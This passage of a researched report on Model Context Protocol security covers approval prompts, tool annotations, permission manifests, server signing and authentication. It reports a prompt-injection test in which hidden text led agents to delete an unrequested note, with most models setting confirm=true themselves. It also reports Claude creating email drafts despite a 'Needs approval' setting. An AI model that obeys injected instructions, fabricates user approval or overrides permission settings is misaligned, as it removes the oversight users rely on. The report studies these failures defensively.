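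The host can ask the user for consent before it forwards a call, or the server can ask through *elicitation*, in which the host passes the server's question on to the user. By default, 32 of the 41 hosts and kits have no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 development kits. An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side either.

Developers of servers and of the applications that connect to them tend to rely on each other to confirm actions with the user. The maintainers of a server for the mapping program QGIS have it skip confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves." Another server asks for confirmation before it deletes a database, but deletes it anyway if the application can't pass the question on to the user. The applications Cline and LibreChat neither pass such questions on nor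 show prompts of their own by default.

Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications and calculated what would happen if developers changed their defaults.

| Default behaviour | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools that trigger a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
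| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool's annotations mark it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The first row covers only open-source applications. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the share without approval from 60.7% to 47.5%. The researchers took the behaviour of those seven from documentation. The 5.4% in the third row is also too low, because the script that searched for destructive tools missed many. Including those raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts and kits.

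Asking the user unless a tool is marked safe looks like the best rule, but it more than doubles the prompts for harmless tools. Yao and colleagues recorded whether the software asks a person, but didn't measure whether the person reads the question. Michael and Roesner cite research from 2014 to 2019 on "privacy fatigue", in which people who faced too many privacy choices tended to ignore warnings or grant too much access. That research predates today's agents, so it doesn't provide an approval rate for them. If the effect carries over, the extra prompts would make the important ones easier to miss, and the rule would protect users less than the table suggests.

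The rule also assumes an honest server, as does the whole study. A hostile recognition company could mark its tool as read-only and avoid the prompt.

### Developers

The developer knows best what a tool does and could describe it once for every user, but many developers leave the description out. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations on 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry. They found that 74% of the tools carry at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% of tools have no annotation.

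The figure for local servers is similar. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled 400 at random and found that 58.8% of their tools had no safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in a curated collection. Studies of well-known servers therefore overstate annotation coverage.

Some existing annotations are wrong. In the sample that Yao and colleagues examined, the remaining 5.4% in the third row of the table consists of destructive tools that are marked as read-only or non-destructive and don't ask for confirmation. Some of these cases may reflect disagreement over what counts as destructive. Even correct annotations currently have little effect, because marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts and kits.

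Tool descriptions have a similar problem, and they matter more because the model chooses tools by reading them. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code in 2,214 Python servers. It flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools it could compare (11.2%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Most of the mismatches concerned what the tool does, and the most common fault was a description that overstated what the code does. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects. In one illustration, a tool described as a weather lookup also stores the city and reports the query to an analytics service.

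The true rate may be higher. Human reviewers overturned the model's judgment on 8 of 200 tools it had flagged and 5 of 200 it had passed. Since the model passed nearly eight times as many tools as it flagged, those error rates imply that about 13% of the tools had a mismatch. An administrator or a model that writes policy from descriptions would have wrong information about roughly one tool in eight.

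Reading the code avoids that problem, at least for servers whose code is available. Bühler and colleagues had one language model read the code of 296 popular servers and draft five manifests for each, which a second model merged into one. This cost about 17 cents per manifest. They then sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 71 didn't reply. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it. The headline accuracy of 80.9% is the share accepted among the 21 manifests that were either accepted or rejected.

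Their second test is more informative. Two of the researchers read the code of 48 servers and wrote manifests by hand, spending about 20 minutes on each. The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 of 816 yes-or-no permission decisions (96.4%) and were identical for 28 servers. That percentage makes the generated manifests look more accurate than they are, because most servers need only a few of the possible permissions, so the correct answer is usually "no". Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were permissions that the generated manifest left out. Omitting a permission is safer than granting an unnecessary one, but it can stop an honest server from working, and someone then has to find out why.

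No developer who replied reported a missing permission. The manifests may have been accurate, or the developers, who can be inattentive too, may have approved them after a quick look. Replies such as "It's accurate, thanks" don't show which happened.

Both tests covered only general kinds of access, such as reading files, and not the specific folder or web address, which determines whether the recognition server can open the payroll files. One developer objected that a server should be able to read only the environment variables it uses. Bühler and colleagues answer that AgentBound asks the user to approve those variables when the server runs. The manifest therefore sets the permissions that are the same for everyone, and a prompt asks each user about those that depend on their own files and accounts.

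### Administrators

An administrator can make those choices once for a whole office, without the pressure of a half-finished task. Unlike a publisher, the administrator also has no reason to lie about the recognition server.

In SAMOS, the gateway that labels tools, every tool needs two labels, plus up to five annotations if the administrator also wants sandbox settings. Trofimov and Novikov found a median of 11 tools per server. An office with a dozen typical servers would therefore need 264 labels and up to 660 annotations, with more work whenever a server adds or changes a tool. Ntousakis acknowledges that manual work may limit the system's scale and lead different offices to label the same tool differently. He tested SAMOS on one known attack and didn't measure how long labelling takes or how often people get it wrong. He leaves automatic labelling to future work.

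The study of destructive tools gives some idea of how consistent such labels would be. Yao and colleagues gave two language models from different companies the same written guide and source code, and the models disagreed about whether a tool was destructive in 11% of cases. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools. They were unsure about four and disagreed with the models' label on five others. In all five cases, the models had called the tool destructive, while the people thought its action, such as renaming a project, was reversible or harmless. Ordinary tools might cause fewer disputes, because a script had picked out the tools in the study as possibly destructive. But administrators might label tools less consistently, since few will read source code with a guide beside them.

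Small offices and people working alone often have no administrator. Pirch and colleagues found that securely running the four OpenClaw-style agents they examined takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. A person who installs such an agent at home has to do this work without an administrator's training.

Companies that build their own agents have a similar gap. Of the 16 development kits that Yao and colleagues examined, 12 let programmers add an approval step, either through a dedicated setting or by inserting their own check before each call. In all 12, the step is off by default.

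### Language models

A model can write a policy in seconds and adapt it to each request. Michael and Roesner sorted the 21 permission systems in their survey by how each one turns the user's wishes into the rules that the software applies. One system appears in three rows of their table because it offers three methods.

| Where the rules come from | Systems |
|---|---|
| A model predicts them from the request, the situation or past choices | 7 |
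| A model translates rules that the user wrote | 4 |
| Ordinary code translates the user's choices | 2 |
| The software applies the user's own rules unchanged | 9 |
| The system keeps no separate set of rules | 1 |

The systems in the first row require the least work from the user, but the model has to predict what the task will need, and its policies are often too narrow. Progent can also apply rules that a person wrote. In the tests described earlier, its model-written rules often allowed only exact values and blocked most open-ended work. CapScope's predictions caused fewer failures, perhaps because they cover folders and kinds of command rather than exact values.

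Grants that are too wide are harder to notice because the task still succeeds. For example, some servers use a setting such as `confirm=true` as their confirmation step, and the model itself can supply it. In a sample of 1,000 servers, Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default ask the user through elicitation before a destructive action. If the host can't pass the question on, 100 of these tools accept the model's setting instead.

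To see what models do with such a setting, the researchers asked agents to delete one note and hid an instruction in the list of notes to delete another. In one version, the hidden text didn't mention the setting, although the tool's schema did. The models tried the second deletion 169 times and supplied the confirmation themselves in 127 of those attempts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried to delete the second note. But when it deleted the note the user wanted deleted, it usually set `confirm=true` on its first call, before the server had asked for confirmation, so the setting recorded an approval that nobody had given. All five models were low-cost. Stronger models might follow fewer hidden instructions, but they could fill in the setting just as easily.

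Commercial products also use models to reduce prompts. Michael and Roesner tried five in May and June 2026.

| Product | What the user can set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Access to folders, when the agent asks | An old session kept its access, and the user couldn't withdraw it in the app |
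| ChatGPT (chat) | Approval of each action that needs permission | No way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Prompts by default, with an optional automatic reviewer | The reviewer covers every tool in a session or none |

The products mostly offered a choice between answering many prompts and letting a model decide where the user couldn't see it. Codex is an exception to the second option because its automatic reviewer is off until the user turns it on. Michael and Roesner reproduced Claude's unprompted drafts at least three times and reported them to Anthropic in July. They couldn't examine any product's internal code, and companies change these features often, so the table describes only that period.

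Only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Only six treat the people who supply tools as possible attackers, and most of the others were designed to guard against an agent that makes mistakes or that an attacker has misled.

### Rights that follow from what the user does

The powerbox avoids these problems by treating the user's choice of a file or recipient as the permission. Its supporters say that this takes no extra attention, which is true when the choice is already part of the task, the host's own dialog presents it, and the permission covers only what the user chose. Picking an invoice to read, a photo to edit or a colleague to write to meets all three conditions.

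Network addresses don't fit so well. When a server that fetches web pages starts under AgentBound, the user has to specify which address it may contact. Someone who wants a program's documentation doesn't normally choose a host name, so this is an extra decision that few people can judge. The developer or an administrator would have to make it.

A host can also treat a user's action as broader permission than the user intended. In the 32 hosts and kits without an approval step, installing a server gives it permission for nearly everything it offers. Selecting a whole documents folder to share one invoice has a similar effect. The Claude drafts are a subtler case. When the researchers asked why it hadn't requested approval, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the inference would be reasonable, since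 they had asked for an email. Even so, Claude overrode a setting they had chosen for this situation.

Permission given this way should also end with the task. Michael and Roesner describe two research systems that turn a user's decision into a lasting rule and give her no way to prevent or reverse the change. A worker who once shared a salary sheet with her manager might not want her agent to treat that as permanent permission.

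The powerbox suits short tasks in which the user knows at the start which items the agent needs. AgentDojo suggests that these make up at most roughly four-fifths of tasks, because in the rest the agent can't know its next step until it has read something. Even in some of those four-fifths, the agent has to look up a file or an address that the user never picked. When the worker asks the agent to deal with the inbox, she has to go back to approving recipients one by one, or let her employer set a limit beforehand, such as replies to existing customers only.

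## Should protection be compulsory, and who would run it?

A policy protects nobody if the host doesn't enforce it, or if servers don't supply the signatures and manifests it relies on. Developers can ignore most of the designs described so far. The argument for making some of them compulsory is that few developers adopt optional security. The argument against is that whoever enforces a requirement also decides who may publish a tool.

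### How many servers check who is calling

MCP has had rules for login since March 2025. How developers have handled those rules is the best available guide to how they would treat a new security rule, although login doesn't protect the office worker from a hostile recognition company.

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found 28,715 candidate addresses using two search engines that index machines on the public internet. They sent each address MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied as live MCP servers. In a random sample of 100, one wasn't really an MCP server.

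| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. In his draft, Sharif cites a smaller scan by TapAuth, which also found that 41% of 518 servers had no authentication.

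*Exposed by Design* found that 91.8% of the 414 servers it tested in depth lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. Open servers are easier to test in depth, which may explain much of the gap. Some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess. Across its wider pool of 640 servers, *Exposed by Design* counted 687 tools that appeared to run commands on the server's machine and required no login.

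Servers that do use OAuth often use it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common flaws were these:

- On 114 servers, a stranger could register a new client and choose any return address for login codes. An attacker who tricks a user into approving such a login receives the code.
- On 81 servers, the client could omit or weaken PKCE, a one-time secret that makes a stolen login code useless to anyone else.
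- On 72 servers, the approval page didn't show where the code would go, so even a user who read the page carefully couldn't have noticed the attack.

The 119 servers are about 5% of those with OAuth. Zhou and colleagues chose them from the 1,118 that let clients register automatically, the feature behind the most common flaw, so the results don't describe the other OAuth servers. Poor OAuth security is also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen in which 97 of 100 login providers left at least one threat unaddressed. The PKCE results look worse for MCP, with 68% of servers accepting weakened requests, compared with 43% of the providers that supported PKCE in the 2022 study.

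PKCE also shows the limits of a binding rule. MCP has required clients to use it since March 2025, but an attacker can write a client that leaves it out. The rule would work if servers had to refuse requests without PKCE. The specification only recommends that they do, and Zhou and colleagues want to make it a requirement. Similarly, requiring every server to sign its tools would do little unless hosts had to refuse servers that didn't.

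### Phasing in signatures

Hosts cannot start refusing unsigned servers immediately, because almost every server is unsigned. The three signing designs described earlier therefore each have a lenient setting for the transition and a strict one for afterwards.

| Design | Unsigned server, lenient setting | Unsigned server, strict setting | Server that stops presenting its credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
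| AttestMCP | Connects with a warning ("permissive"), or after the user agrees ("prompt") | Refused | Triggers a warning if the client remembers a valid certificate |
| MCPS | Connects at level L0, with no checks | Refused if the host sets a minimum above L0 | Treated like any server without MCPS |
| Attested admission | Fails the check, but the host may proceed | Refused | Fails the check again |

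The settings differ mainly in what happens by default. Maloyan and Namiot make "permissive" the default during migration, and admit that users will keep that setting if most servers remain unsigned, "negating security benefits". Sharif requires that software without MCPS keep working unchanged, which makes L0 the natural starting point. He also lets a server set a minimum level for clients, so a bank's server could reject a host without a recognised passport.

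Metere takes more care to stop a host from mistaking a failure for success. In the lenient edition of his software, a failed check still returns an error, and the host must explicitly choose to continue. The software records the warning in a tamper-evident log. The strict edition would still refuse most public servers, so Metere exempts the ones his company's signed software connects to, such as Google's.

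*Pinning*, in which AttestMCP stores past certificates, is the most useful of these transition measures because it gives a guarantee for servers that have already adopted signatures without affecting the others.

### Why a warning protects so little

As long as a host accepts unsigned servers, the user's only protection from a hostile one is the warning. That warning is informative only if honest servers rarely trigger it.

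Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 servers, of which 10 are hostile and unsigned. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for others.

| Honest servers that sign | Honest servers that trigger a warning | Warnings that point to a hostile server |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 891 | 1 in 90 |
| 90% | 99 | 1 in 11 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

When few servers sign, ignoring the warning about unsigned servers is the right choice about 99% of the time, so users soon learn to ignore it. Refusing unsigned servers would then block 891 honest tools along with 10 hostile ones. At 99% adoption, it would block 10 of each. Developers have little reason to sign until hosts refuse unsigned servers, but hosts that do so before most developers sign would block too many honest tools.

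An employer can solve this problem on its own. If its agents use a dozen known servers, it can require signatures from the servers' operators, or sign approvals itself, and refuse everything else. A general chat client can't do that without losing some users to a more permissive rival, because its users want to connect to any server they find online.

If compulsory signing were free and easy, the 10 hostile publishers would sign too, and the warnings would no longer help to find them. The host could still block an attacker's key and, with it, every tool released under that key. How much that hurts the attacker depends on how hard it is to get another key, and therefore on who issues the identities.

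### One authority, a federation or a web of trust

Maloyan and Namiot compare three ways to decide whose signatures count. A single central authority could approve every server. Several authorities could each approve some servers and recognise one another's approvals. Or developers could vouch for one another without any authority, which is called a *web of trust*.

| Model | Who can shut out a publisher | What a hobbyist needs | What happens after a wrong approval |
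|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority | The authority, on every host | Whatever the authority demands | Every host is affected, but one revocation can fix it |
| Federation | Each vendor, on its own hosts | Proof that satisfies one vendor | Hosts of the other vendors may accept it too |
| Web of trust | Nobody alone | People who will vouch for them | Fewer hosts are affected, but nobody can revoke it for all of them |

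The last two columns are partly inferred from how each model works. Maloyan and Namiot compare the models only briefly, warning of a single point of failure in the central model, difficult coordination in a federation, and too much complexity for users in a web of trust. There, the office worker would have to judge both whether a stranger's tool is honest and whether a second stranger is a good judge of that.

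One proposal is for a federation run by the companies that make hosts, such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains. They already have the staff and can revoke a certificate quickly, but they also sell products that compete with some of the servers they would approve. A vendor that refused a rival's server could call the refusal a security decision, and the rival would then have to persuade another member to sign the server and the vendor to accept that signature.

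Commercial publishers in this scheme prove that they control a web address by adding a record to its settings. Open-source developers link their certificate to an account on a package registry such as npm, and the authority verifies the maintainer's identity, though the proposal doesn't specify how. Requiring a passport scan would exclude developers who work under a pseudonym, but if an email address were enough, an attacker could create a new identity in minutes.

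MCPS needs no central service, so it appears more open, but hosts treat passports from unknown authorities as L0. A new authority therefore achieves little until host developers add its key to their lists. Most users will never edit their host's default list, so whoever writes it decides which publishers are trusted.

Under MCPS, an authority can confirm a publisher's web address with an automated challenge, so a hobbyist may only have to pay for the address. A developer who only publishes packages that people run on their own machines would apparently still need an address to reach L3. Few hobbyists could afford the security audit for L4 unless someone else paid.

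Long lists of authorities are also weak, because an impostor needs to deceive only the most careless one. Metere's cap on what each key can be used to approve reduces the damage. In his development version, a community key can be used to approve servers only for data up to the internal sensitivity level. Hosts could similarly limit an authority to certain publishers or kinds of server, though each limit adds a rule to maintain.

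### HTTPS: free certificates, then warnings

Supporters of compulsion often point to the web, where encryption was once optional and is now nearly universal. Site owners generally paid for a certificate and installed it by hand until December 2015, when the non-profit authority Let's Encrypt began issuing them for free. Its software proves control of a web address automatically, without identifying the owner.

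Google's Chrome browser then put more pressure on sites to encrypt. In January 2017 it began marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. In Mozilla's Firefox data, the encrypted share of page loads rose from 46% to 67% during 2017 and was 81% by February 2020. Free certificates and browser warnings overlapped, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Browsers still loaded unencrypted pages, so encryption was not compulsory.

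The same history suggests that a cheap identity check would not keep out criminals. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, found that about half of phishing sites used HTTPS in the third quarter of 2018, and 84% did by the end of 2020. Let's Encrypt had never promised that the sites it certified were honest. If passports for MCP servers were free, malicious servers would probably get them too.

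Browser makers have also had to deal with authorities that failed. In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, the company went bankrupt within weeks, and the Dutch government had to replace certificates on its own sites.

Punishing a larger authority that way is harder. Early in 2020, Let's Encrypt found a fault in its checks that affected about three million certificates. It revoked about 1.7 million by its deadline but left more than a million in place because revoking them would have broken working websites. An authority that signed most MCP servers would also have to choose between leaving doubtful approvals valid and disabling tools that people depend on.

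### ActiveX: signatures without a sandbox

ActiveX controls were small programs that a web page could install in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. They ran with all the user's rights, like most local MCP servers today. Microsoft introduced a system for signing them in 1996, and by default the browser later blocked unsigned controls from the internet and asked the user about signed ones.

That is close to compulsory signing, and it failed almost at once. In 1996 the programmer Fred McLain published a control that shut down the visitor's computer, signed with a valid certificate from the authority VeriSign. Such a certificate cost an individual about $20 a year and a company about $400, so the price kept out few people. VeriSign revoked McLain's certificate, but a malicious publisher could have done the damage before then.

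VeriSign made a more serious mistake in January 2001, when it issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to someone who falsely claimed to work there. The certificates didn't include an address where browsers could check whether VeriSign had revoked them, so Microsoft had to release a software update to block them. MCPS avoids this problem because hosts get the address of the revocation service from the authority.

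ActiveX used a signature to identify a program's publisher and a prompt to ask the user whether to run it, but it didn't limit what the program could do afterwards. Microsoft left ActiveX out of its Edge browser in 2015. For local MCP servers, this history favours compulsory sandboxes over compulsory signatures. A host can start every unfamiliar server in a sandbox without checking who wrote it, so the requirement doesn't need an authority to verify publishers. It also doesn't exclude hobbyists, though they would need to supply a manifest or have one generated for them.

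### npm: optional provenance

In April 2023 npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, began accepting provenance statements, which are free and optional. When the feature left its trial stage that autumn, GitHub, which owns npm, counted about 3,800 projects using it, out of more than two million packages. That share, less than 0.2%, understates the benefit because widely used packages had more reason to adopt the feature.

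Users could install a package that had no provenance statement, so an attacker with a stolen publishing token could release a hostile version without one. Most people who installed it wouldn't notice. Provenance mainly helped people who looked for it, as investigators did in the cases described earlier.

The package manager pnpm later added a setting that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of the package's earlier releases. This is pinning applied to packages, and it doesn't require everyone else to adopt provenance first. The setting is off by default.

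The free statements also had a less obvious drawback. At launch, npm accepted them only from supported cloud build services, so a hobbyist who built packages on a laptop had to move to one of those services to get one. Making provenance compulsory would have given the companies that ran the services a say in who could publish. MCP hosts that required it would depend on the same companies, since npm distributes many of the local servers they run.

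### Who is pressing for compulsion

The NSA's guidance of May 2026, the strongest official statement so far, tells organisations to sign MCP messages, give them expiry times, protect them against replay, and isolate each tool with operating system controls. It advises caution with tools that agents discover while running, unless the host can verify where they came from. It also suggests that organisations enrol the servers they use in an internal registry, which would make each organisation its own authority.

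The guidance is advisory and doesn't specify whose signatures a host should accept. The agency's responsibilities include defence contractors' networks, and those contractors may have practical reasons to follow the guidance.

Accreditation may do more than advice to get organisations to adopt protection. Metere points out that NIST SP 800-53, a US standard for security controls, calls for organisations to limit each program to the access it needs, control the flow of data between sensitivity levels, and keep records of access decisions. He argues that a bank, hospital or government department can't meet the standard if its host can't tell servers apart. Such an organisation could make signed approvals compulsory for itself without waiting for anyone else. Metere sells software to these customers, so he has an interest in the argument, but the gap he describes is real.

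Internet standards are further off. Sharif labels his MCPS draft as intended for the IETF's standards track, but that label doesn't imply IETF endorsement. His August revision expires on 22 February 2027 unless he renews it. Even a finished IETF standard would bind only those who chose to implement it.

Companies that control a widely used host or operating system can act sooner. In May 2025 Microsoft announced security requirements for MCP servers that wanted to be listed in a registry built into Windows. Publishers would have to sign their code, declare the privileges their servers need and submit to security testing, and their tool definitions couldn't change at run time. These requirements combine several of the designs, but they let Microsoft alone decide which servers qualify, and they apply only to servers that seek listing there. Anthropic's directory has a similar limit, because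 a user can still connect Claude to a server that isn't listed.

### What a compulsory rule in MCP would need

A rule in the protocol itself would reach every host, and would take longest. According to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, any new protocol feature needs a formal proposal, which goes through these steps:

1. The author persuades a working group to sponsor the proposal. The maintainers can sponsor one themselves but generally don't.
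2. The author builds a working prototype that reviewers can run. A design on paper is not enough.
3. The Core Maintainers accept it, reject it or return it with comments. They look for a clear benefit, community support, and fit with the roadmap and design principles.
4. The author writes the text for the specification and completes a reference implementation.
5. Someone writes a conformance test, and a file that links every "must" and "should" in the proposal to a check or a documented exclusion.

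The maintainers close a proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days, though its author can revive it by finding one. Finding a sponsor is awkward for signing, because signing belongs to the Security Interest Group, and interest groups can't sponsor proposals. The group would have to start a working group or persuade an existing one to sponsor the proposal. The guidelines also advise authors to try an idea as an extension first where possible, which would leave signing optional.

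Metere already has running code and test cases, so he could probably meet the requirements for a prototype and tests. Agreement is harder, because testing whether a host rejects a forged signature doesn't determine which authorities the host should trust. He leaves that choice to each deployment, which makes the proposal easier to accept but postpones the dispute over exclusion.

In late November 2026, Model Context Protocol's index listed 46 accepted and final proposals, and none of their titles mentions signing or attestation. One proposal from July 2025 sets security requirements for clients that install local servers, so the maintainers are willing to impose requirements on hosts in some cases. A rule about sandboxes would fit that precedent more easily than a rule about whose signatures to accept.

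Compulsory protection would also conflict with the maintainers' promise of stability, because refusing unsigned servers would break nearly all existing servers. The maintainers removed sessions in July 2026 in a release that broke existing software, and said then that they didn't intend breaking changes to be the norm. Any proposal that isn't backward compatible must state how severe the break is and how developers can migrate.

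The maintainers might make protection compulsory gradually, as they are doing with the replacement of automatic client registration. The July revision deprecated that feature in favour of a safer method, in which a client's identity is a web address where it publishes its details. The old method still works, and under the new policy the maintainers must wait at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature. If the revision planned for 30 March 2027 deprecated unsigned servers, which is very unlikely given how soon its review closes, they would remain valid until at least the end of March 2028. Individual hosts could refuse them earlier.
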